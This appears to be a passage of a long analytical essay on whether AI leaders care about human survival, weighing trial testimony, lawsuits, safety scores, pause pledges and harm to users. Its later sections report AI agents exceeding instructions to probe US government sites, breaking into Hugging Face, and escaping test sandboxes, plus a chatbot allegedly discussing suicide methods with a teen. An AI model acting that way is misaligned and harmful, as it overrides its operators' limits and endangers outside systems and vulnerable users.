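In a stronger version of the testimony, Musk says under oath that Page would accept human extinction as long as AI survived. That wording does not appear in Roytburg's report, in Wang's, or in Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. Wang comes closest, reporting that Page had called Musk the name "for prioritizing human survival" and that Musk found Page's stance "insane". Unless the official transcript contains the stronger wording, it would be a mistake to treat it as Musk's sworn testimony, let alone as Page's belief.

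In every version, Page is relaxed about machines overtaking us, and in most he treats Musk's loyalty to humans as a prejudice. That is some evidence for claim (a), that he welcomed replacement, at least in the mid-2010s. The versions differ over whether he expected people to be harmed. If he thought that free digital minds would almost certainly be good for everyone, he may have been badly wrong about safety without wanting anyone to die. If he instead had in mind a competition that "the best" wins, that is much more ominous, because humans might lose it.

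Page seems never to have given his own account of the quarrel in public. He has given very few interviews since then, so his silence is not much of an admission. The nearest thing to a reply is a remark at a TED event, where he called Musk's plan to back up humanity on Mars "a worthy goal". But he was praising a friend's project, and he may count digital minds as part of humanity, so the remark is only weak evidence against the charge of indifference.

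### Brockman's journal

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, in 2024. He accused them of turning a charity into a business that made them rich. Musk's lawyers read parts of Brockman's journal to the jury. The passages about money date from 2017, when the founders had realised how much computing power they would need and were arguing about who should control the company that would raise the money to pay for it.

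The most quoted line has at least two versions. Wang gives it as a question, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" KTVU's reporter in the courtroom heard a statement, "Financially that would take me to 1-billion dollars", in an entry from August 2017 that also described the moment as "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". The difference matters because the question sounds as if the diarist was looking for a way to become a billionaire, while the statement could mean he noticed that a plan he favoured for other reasons would also make him one.

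In another entry, Brockman wrote of the nonprofit: "Can't see us turning this into a for-profit, without a very nasty fight." This shows that he was considering the change and expected resistance, but not that he had decided on it or thought it was wrong.

Brockman testified that the entries expressed frustration, not a plan, and that he had never meant anyone to read them. He said the mission had always come first for him and money second. Musk's lawyer asked how often he had rehearsed that explanation. Brockman's stake in OpenAI was by then worth nearly $30 billion, and the lawyer asked why, if he had wanted a billion, he didn't give the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyer called such questions "theatrical grandstanding".

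The journal is good evidence that Brockman wanted to be very rich, because the wish is unflattering and he didn't write it for others to read. It is much weaker evidence of how strong that wish was compared with his other aims, because people write in diaries about whatever is bothering them that day and rarely about convictions they take for granted. Brockman's own ranking of his motives is no better evidence, since he gave it as a defendant with $30 billion to protect.

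A for-profit company would have helped Brockman make money, escape Musk and pay for the research. Because all three motives favored the same decision, we can't tell from it which mattered most. The question about the $29 billion was meant to find a case where they conflicted. But most people who believe in their work still keep their pay, so the fact that he kept the shares shows only that he was unwilling to give up nearly everything.

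None of this concerns human survival. Someone could want a billion dollars whether he was terrified of extinction or had never thought about it. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, largely excluded the subject, telling the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". When Musk said that the worst outcome was "that AI kills everyone", she ordered him not to say such things again.

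The most relevant testimony concerned a staff meeting in February 2018, at which Musk announced he was leaving OpenAI. Josh Achiam, now the company's chief futurist, testified that Musk wanted to build general AI very fast because he feared what someone else would do with it. Achiam told him this was unsafe and reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Brockman recalled Musk saying, "If the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not, there's no purpose." Colleagues later gave Achiam a golden trophy in the shape of a jackass, inscribed with a message to never stop being a jackass for safety. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, presented it.

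If the witnesses remember correctly, Musk argued, as the careful laboratories do now, that good people must develop the technology first. That is closer to recklessness than to indifference. Both witnesses had reasons to make him look bad, since Brockman was a defendant and Achiam owns more than $50 million of OpenAI. The trophy is weak evidence in Amodei's favour, because in 2018 he had no company of his own to promote and no public audience for the joke.

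### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the case. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the time limit barred both of his claims, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jurors therefore did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI do anything wrong, or whether, as OpenAI argued, Musk had himself acted badly by trying to hire its staff for a rival project.

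The jury made no finding about whether Altman or Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit, or about their motives. The verdict bears at most on Musk's state of mind, since the jurors evidently believed he had noticed the conduct he complained of more than three years before suing, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

Both sides claimed more than that. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk wrote that there was "no question" that the two men had enriched themselves by stealing a charity. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) points out that the verdict form shows answers only to the questions about timing. Musk was right that the jury had not decided his main accusation, but that doesn't make the accusation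 true.

He said he would appeal. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge thought an appeal might be difficult, because his deadline for suing depended on facts and the jury had plenty of evidence for its answer. A private message suggests that he also had other aims. After settlement talks failed just before the trial, he texted Brockman that Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America" by the end of the week. The judge did not let the jury see the message.

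### A slide without an author

The Axios article of 25 November about handover also mentions an Anthropic slide. According to Mills, it was a product vision slide "from several years ago", revealed during litigation, that summed up the company's "vision for a better world" as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". She does not give the slide's author or exact date, or name the lawsuit.

Without those facts, the slide is weak evidence. A founder may have shown it to investors in earnest, a product manager may have written it as a joke, or a team may have been asked to compare it with other visions. The phrase seems contradictory, because AI researchers describe an AI as "in a box" when it is confined so that it can't act on the world, and a god confined that way would struggle to rule. The contradiction makes a joke somewhat more likely, though people also write contradictory things on serious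 slides.

Taken at face value, the slide describes handing power to AI in a utopia that presumably still has people in it. It would be fair evidence that someone at Anthropic liked the idea of rule by AI, but not that anyone there was content for humanity to die out. A spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. That statement describes the company's current position but doesn't explain what the slide meant to the people who made it.

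### How courts decide what someone was thinking

Courts routinely have to reach conclusions about people's minds. In 1885 an English court ruled against company directors who had told investors they were borrowing to expand the business, when they mainly wanted to pay off pressing debts. Lord Justice Bowen remarked that a man's state of mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion, though very hard to prove.

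Judges and juries usually infer a person's state of mind from what he said, what others had told him, what he did next, and what anyone in his position would have noticed. California's criminal courts instruct jurors that if the circumstances reasonably support two conclusions about a defendant's intent, and one of them is innocent, they must choose the innocent one. A civil court decides only which conclusion is more likely.

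Knowledge is often the easiest state of mind to prove, because it leaves records. In California, for example, a court that convicts someone of drunk driving warns him that driving drunk can kill and that he could be charged with murder if it does. If he later kills someone, prosecutors can use that warning as evidence that he knew the danger. The statement on extinction that Altman, Hassabis and others signed in 2023 could similarly serve as evidence that they had considered the possibility.

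Indifference is much harder to prove than knowledge of the danger, because leaders who care can behave in the same way as leaders who don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators would find a written warning in a leader's files 80% of the time if he knew of the danger and 5% of the time if he didn't. Finding one gives a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises an even chance that he knew to 94%. Now suppose he carried on building. An indifferent leader would do so 95% of the time and a leader who cares 70% of the time, because he may believe a worse company would take his place. The likelihood ratio is less than 1.4, which raises an even chance of indifference to only about 58%.

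During cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk, and he said it does. When the lawyer asked whether xAI has that risk, he said "Yes". His answer is strong evidence that he knew of the risk, but it doesn't show whether he runs xAI because he doesn't care or because he trusts himself more than he trusts Altman.

American law uses "indifference" in a sense that is easier to prove than a lack of feeling. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prison officials show "deliberate indifference" to an inmate's safety only if they know of a substantial risk and fail to respond reasonably. A court may infer that knowledge from how obvious the risk was, and officials who responded reasonably are not liable even if the inmate was harmed. The Court treated deliberate indifference as a form of recklessness, so an official who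 felt terrible about the danger but did nothing could still be liable. Applied by analogy to AI leaders, the test would depend on their precautions rather than their feelings.

Proving knowledge can still be difficult, especially when the defendant is a company with thousands of employees, because a company does not automatically know what a new employee knows. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had failed, even on its second attempt, to make a plausible case that OpenAI *knowingly* obtained or used secrets from xAI's former staff.

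### A lawsuit built on the leaders' own warnings

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves.

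In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs accuse the companies of knowing that they have no reliable way to control their systems. In the introduction, the plaintiffs agree with the companies' warnings ("Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong") and quote Altman, Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg on the dangers. They also quote a warning in a filing for Anthropic's share sale that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. The filing is better evidence than a podcast because false statements in it carry legal penalties. The plaintiffs also list cases since July in which AI agents broke into outside systems. A company that has investigated such a case can't easily deny knowing that it could happen again.

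Some of the quotations are weaker evidence than they look. In 2015 Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. This sounds like a deadpan joke, though he had written much the same in earnest that February. The complaint also says that he prepares for survival because AI might attack us. But in the *New Yorker* profile this comes from, he mentioned a synthetic virus first, and nuclear war as well. His supplies included antibiotics and gas masks, which would be of little use against a superintelligence.

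The plaintiffs may not need to prove anything about the leaders' feelings, because California courts have generally held that someone suing under this law need not show that the defendant intended harm. The quotations help the plaintiffs mainly as evidence that the danger is real, since a company will find it awkward to call a risk imaginary after its chief executive has estimated its probability. The companies could answer that a warning about future systems does not admit that the ones they sell now are dangerous.

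Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) noted the day after the filing that no court had ruled on these allegations and no defendant had responded. Whatever the outcome, the suit may make leaders more guarded. Zuckerberg's quotation, about "making sure humanity maintains control", is the mildest of the four men's, and he is the one who spent years playing down the danger. If frank warnings become evidence against the companies whose leaders give them, lawyers will advise those leaders to give fewer, and outsiders will have even less evidence of what the leaders think.

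## What the companies do about catastrophic risk

Lawyers can persuade a chief executive to say less about extinction, but the company still releases models, keeps or breaks its promises, and supports or opposes new laws. These actions are also evidence about motives. Almost any action can look damning or admirable in hindsight, so it helps to decide beforehand what an indifferent leader, a self-interested one and a worried one would each do.

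Two law professors have tested a different group of chief executives in this way. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large American companies, published a statement in which 181 of them promised to deliver value to all their "stakeholders", meaning workers, customers, suppliers and local communities as well as shareholders. In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) examined whether the signatories meant to change how they treated these groups or had signed mostly for show. The two explanations predict different wording in corporate governance documents, so the professors collected more than 600 such documents from 128 of the signatory companies and checked what the companies did with them over the next two years.

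Almost none of the companies that revised their governance guidelines changed the company's stated purpose, and most of the revised guidelines still put shareholders first. Shareholders of 26 companies submitted proposals about carrying out the pledge. All 26 companies opposed them, and most said explicitly that signing the pledge required no changes. Only one company's bylaws mentioned stakeholders in any relevant way, and no company's guidelines tied directors' pay to how stakeholders fared. Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the pledge was mostly for show.

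The Roundtable's president, Joshua Bolten, had written on the pledge's first anniversary that companies "have held to their commitments". He could have been right about some of them, since a company can raise wages without changing its bylaws. A company's lawyers also have reason to deny that a pledge is binding, because admitting it could help someone sue. And a study of signatories alone can't show whether they treated workers better than similar companies that never signed. *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) tests the pledge again with commercial data and mentions another of the critics' worries, that such promises let chief executives benefit themselves under the guise of protecting others. An executive who answers to everybody can justify nearly any decision, and one who says he works for humanity can justify even more.

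### What each explanation predicts

The same method works for AI leaders. The table lists three hypothetical leaders. The first gives no weight to human survival, the second wants profit, and the third sincerely wants people to survive.

| Act | Indifferent leader | Self-interested leader | Concerned leader | Do the predictions differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting binding limits on his own company | Only if they serve some other aim | Only if they hurt rivals more or prevent stricter ones | Yes, if they reduce the danger, even at a loss | Yes, if the limits cost his company more than its rivals |
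| Keeping a promise that has become expensive | Only if it serves some other aim | Only while breaking it would cost more | Usually, unless keeping it would increase the danger | Yes |
| Delaying a release | Only under pressure | If the model could cause lawsuits or a scandal | Also if outsiders would never notice the danger | Yes, if the danger is hidden |
| Funding safety work | Enough to look respectable | Enough to make products reliable and attract staff | More than that | Only on the amount |
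| Disclosing his company's failures | If they would come out anyway | If they would come out anyway | Also when nobody would have found out | Yes, if the failure was secret |
| Spending on politics | On rules that serve his other aims | On rules that raise profits | On rules that reduce the danger, even costly ones | Yes, if safer rules would cut profits |

The indifferent leader and the self-interested one behave much alike in every row. They would behave differently if racing lost money with no prospect of earning it back, since a leader who wanted fame would continue while one who wanted profit would stop. AI companies have not reached that point, so their conduct can show more or less concern for survival but can hardly distinguish indifference from greed.

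### Two sets of scores

In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Among other things, they agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, to label AI-generated sound and pictures, and to protect their models' "weights", the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. The average score was 53%.

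The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and focuses more on catastrophe. The institute, a campaigning organisation that Tegmark chairs, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the highest scores were 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where 4 is an A.

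| Company | White House promises it could document | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ |
| Google | 76.7% | C (Google DeepMind) |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | Not graded |
| Meta | 66.7% | Fourth of nine |
| Amazon | 66.7% | Not graded |
| Apple | 13.3% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F |

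The order of the top three companies in the White House column means little. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 24 and Google 23, but the two researchers who scored the companies initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgements, or about seven per company. Apple's score of four is a real shortfall, though Apple had only a few months between signing and the cut-off.

The scores on individual promises are more revealing. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, though Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards this anyway. Only two, Google and Inflection, could show that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies on zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above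 66.7%.) If the companies were motivated by commercial self-interest, we would expect them to do what is profitable and neglect the rest. However, a zero means only that a company published no adequate evidence, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security that could help thieves. Several of the eleven also build few models of their own.

The companies did worst in the Index on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, the best grade is a D+ and six companies have an F. The panel gave credit for research on reading a model's internal workings and its written reasoning, but objected that "detection is not prevention". It is hard to judge anyone's motives from a low grade here, because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and a company that cared deeply might also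 get a D.

The graders were not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against AI risk and that several panellists share its fears. Four companies did not answer the institute's survey, including all three that failed, so their grades partly reflect their failure to respond. Mistral replied that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights and leave customers to add their own safeguards, and that it is also risky for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe. Tegmark told Axios that more than half the companies had filled in the survey and that this "shows that they care", but filling in a survey takes so little effort that it is very weak evidence of this.

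Musk's company, xAI, is the hardest case for judging leaders by what they say. Musk puts the chance of doom at about 20%, yet the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, and said that nothing connects its danger thresholds to decisions about release. A grudge probably doesn't explain the F grade, because Musk once gave the institute $10 million. xAI may do more than it discloses. But if Musk believed his own estimate and gave it much weight, he would surely have built a safety team that outsiders could find.

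### Promises to pause

A safety framework is a company's published plan for what it will do as its models grow more dangerous. It sets thresholds, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards required at each one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, promising to pause if its models' capabilities outgrew its safeguards.

Since then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The panel called this moving the goalposts. One of its members, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic made its change in the third version of its framework, in February 2026. Its chief science officer,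 Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training models while competitors raced ahead.

That defence has some merit. In the hypothetical race between a careful company and a rival, a leader who cared only about survival should build if the rival was likely enough to build anyway. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, so it could have used the same argument then. By 2026, governments had still not brought in the binding rules that might have made everyone pause together, and a pause had become far more expensive. Anthropic can cite the lack of rules and its critics can cite the expense, but both would have pushed the company towards breaking the promise. Breaking it therefore counts against Anthropic's sincerity, though less than it would if a pause by Anthropic alone were certain to make people safer.

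OpenAI has a mixed record. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. That September, Marcus (2024) wrote in *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* that dozens of tech leaders had signed the 2023 warning about extinction and "not one of those leaders appears to have slowed down one bit".

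That is no longer true of OpenAI. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not only before release, for any model that reaches its "Critical" threshold. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that threshold roughly when it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing, had reached this threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI made this decision without waiting for tests to prove that Astra had reached the threshold, as a company looking for a loophole could have done.

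OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. The company estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored. On 25 September it paused training again, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. According to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

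A self-interested leader might well have done the same. In July OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and another such attack could have led to lawsuits, new laws and the loss of large customers. By contrast, breaking the promise about computing power in 2024 had brought OpenAI only a week of embarrassment. The pauses are therefore moderate evidence that OpenAI takes the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence of why it does.

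Disclosure of secret failures is a better test, and Anthropic has disclosed some. In *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and revealed three cases in which its models had escaped the test environment. Two of the affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them. The newspaper also reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. The disclosure is not conclusive. A leader who cared only about profit would have been tempted to say nothing, but he might also have feared that the victims would find out later, particularly after the uproar over Hugging Face. OpenAI's disclosures in September are harder to interpret, because outsiders were also investigating. Condon reports that the evaluator Transluce separately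 described agents, apparently OpenAI's, that tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

### Laws and election money

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, was an early test of whether AI companies would accept binding limits. It would have required the developers of the largest models to prepare safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that regulation should be left to the federal government, which had no such law and was not close to passing one. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill although it would have applied to his company, xAI. Because xAI was well behind its rivals at the time, a rule that slowed everyone might have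 helped him, but his support is still better evidence of concern than anything he has said in interviews. The governor vetoed the bill.

Amodei favoured lighter rules for some time. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argued that his plan to require transparency first and add binding rules later didn't match the dangers he described. California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass even a light transparency law. In June 2026 Amodei went further. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and expected critics to see this as an attempt to lock in Anthropic's lead.

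<br>

AI companies, their executives and their investors have backed their views on regulation with political donations. Leading the Future, a political committee with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to elect candidates who favour light regulation. It argues that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. Meta set up its own committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei promised substantial financial backing for his policy proposals.

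Spending money to fight regulation is consistent with commercial self-interest, but also with an honest belief that the danger is tiny, which Andreessen says he has held for years. The same spending would be stronger evidence against a donor who called the danger grave. Anthropic gave $20 million to a cause that would restrict it, though perhaps not by much, since many of the rules resemble what it already does. The sum was also small for a company valued at $965 billion in June, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). It was roughly equivalent to $10 from someone with $500,000.

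### The call to slow down

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

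On 12 September Amodei published his essay arguing that the companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably the same day. Altman wrote that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that no competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement.

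Amodei saw antitrust law as an obstacle. It exists to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and a good purpose is not much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers justify its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had warned in June that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei therefore asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start.

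Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company that includes xAI. They claim that the leaders' public replies, together with the July statement, amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to each company deciding separately to slow down, only to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The companies did not immediately respond. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also fears that AI could kill everyone, but thinks private deals between the companies would make that more likely.

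The lawsuit shows that Amodei's worry about the law was reasonable, so his request for a waiver was more than an excuse for delay. But the law already allows any of these companies to slow down alone. Umoh observes that the limits Amodei proposes depend on coordination across the industry. A self-interested leader could insist on coordination as readily as one who cares, so agreement in principle is very weak evidence of the four men's motives.

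They also risked little by asking for regulation that month, because President Trump had made it plain that he wouldn't grant it. He told reporters that the US was not going to be "putting on brakes".

One proposal did not depend on the US government. Amodei wanted each leading company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to it. This comes closer to credible evidence that a leader cares about the risk, because a leader who cuts corners in private has much more to lose from such access than a careful one. Its strength as evidence will depend on whether the evaluators can see the important decisions and publish their findings.

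Some people who share Amodei's fears think he asks for too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, commends him for writing publicly but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants the companies to pause research as soon as possible and governments to negotiate an international deal. The two men disagree about how hard the problem is and what China would do. If Lifland is right, Amodei's plan could end in disaster, but that wouldn't show that Amodei cares less than Lifland does about avoiding one.

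### From a company's act to a leader's motive

A chief executive does not decide alone what his company does. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and within days nearly all the staff had demanded his return and the company had rehired him. Marcus suspects that the employees mainly wanted to save a sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion. The board had the formal power to remove Altman but could not keep him out. A leader who wanted to halt development for a year would face similar pressure from staff and investors, and his board might replace him with somebody more willing to continue. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is now tied to AI, so he would also face pressure from well outside his company.

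Leaders can also use such pressures as an excuse. OpenAI's framework lets its leadership reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, subject to oversight by a board committee, and the Future of Life Institute wants the company to remove that power. If Altman overruled the group to release a model, he could not plausibly blame the company's structure, and the decision would be much better evidence about him than the company's average grade. At Google DeepMind, the institute found it unclear which body could halt a release without the executives' consent, so outsiders would find it hard to know whom to credit or blame.

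Constraints can also make a company look better than its leader. Five companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. All three imaginary leaders would obey the law, so a framework that the law requires is no evidence of which one is in charge. The same is true of most cheap precautions. Testing a chatbot for bomb-making advice prevents real harm, but it also prevents bad publicity, so even an executive who had never thought about human survival would pay for it. Critics who dismiss such measures as being for show and defenders who present them as proof of conscience both infer too much from them.

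A leader's personal acts can be just as uninformative about motives. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) describes how tech billionaires have prepared for a collapse. Altman told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that he had guns, gold, potassium iodide and "a big patch of land in Big Sur I can fly to". Zuckerberg has built an underground space of about 5,000 square feet in Hawaii, which he calls a "little shelter" and says is not a doomsday bunker. Thiel obtained a New Zealand passport and owns a large property there. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly told colleagues that they were "definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI".

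Altman's supplies are better suited to a pandemic or a nuclear war than to a hostile superintelligence. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Sutskever wanted the bunker because governments would covet the technology and its inventors would need protection. This counts against the critics' view that these men will escape the consequences of what they build.

The shelters show that their owners take some kind of disaster seriously and want to survive it. They are weak evidence of whether the owners care about humanity, because people who care and people who don't may both buy one for their own safety. Owning a shelter could affect what someone does later, if he comes to believe that he would be safe when others were not. It would be more useful to know whether he had ever paid for a shelter that his neighbours could use, since that would show some concern for other people.

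## How the same leaders treat harm to people living now

Nobody can compare a leader's professed concern about extinction with results, because extinction hasn't happened. Harm to people alive now leaves evidence, including chat logs, budgets and deaths, and some AI leaders had the power to prevent part of it. If critics are right that these men don't care how people fare, their indifference ought to be visible in how they handled this harm.

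Harm alone doesn't prove indifference, since careful people cause accidents too. Three facts help distinguish indifference from error: what the leader knew, what a remedy would have cost, and how fast he acted once told of the harm.

When a manager refuses to make a safety fix, its cost puts an upper limit on how much he values the lives it would save. Suppose he knows that a fix would prevent ten deaths a year. If it costs $2 million a year and he refuses, he values each life at less than $200,000, far below the figure of about $13 million that US transport regulators use. If it costs $2 billion a year, his refusal shows only that he values each life at less than $200 million, as nearly everyone does. If he doubts that the fix would work, his refusal may show nothing about his values.

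How quickly a leader responds to a clear warning matters because the leader can no longer plead ignorance. In 1982 seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had poisoned. Within a week Johnson & Johnson recalled about 31 million bottles, at a cost of around $100 million. The recall also saved the brand, so acting fast doesn't prove that a company cares. A company's motives are easier to judge when it is slow to adopt a cheap remedy.

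### ChatGPT and users in crisis

Adam Raine, a Californian schoolboy, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and later confided in it about wanting to die. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August. The family's *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC that October, alleges that the chatbot drew him away from his family, discussed methods with him and offered to help write a note.

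They also allege that OpenAI's automatic moderation system flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, and ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age. Yet OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation. Nobody knows about a flag that no employee reads, so the flags are weak evidence about Altman. If the figures are right, though, OpenAI had built a system to detect self-harm risk without connecting it to anything that would have protected the boy. The system was also unreliable, since it scored the last and most alarming photograph he sent at 0% for self-harm risk.

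The company's rules are better evidence about people, because people wrote them. Its 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before launching its GPT-4o model, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood", to encourage them to seek support, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it removed self-harm from the list of disallowed content and instructed the model to take extra care instead. Ostrovsky (2025) reports that the amended complaint changed the family's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages.

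The lawyers say OpenAI made these changes to keep users talking, but someone who cared about suicidal users could also have made them. A flat refusal could leave a desperate person feeling more alone. The 2022 rule, as the lawyers quote it, covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which is narrower than any mention of suicide, and the later rules still barred the model from encouraging self-harm.

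The allegations about testing are harder to excuse. According to Edelson PC, Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google by a day, squeezed months of safety testing into a week and overruled staff who wanted longer. GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm test that used one question at a time, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it over several turns, which is how people use it. If Altman did overrule his staff, he knew they thought the checks inadequate, which is closer to recklessness than to an honest mistake.

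OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the court the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. These points could defeat the claim that ChatGPT caused his death, but they do little to answer the charge of carelessness, since people with a history of suicidal thoughts need the safeguards most.

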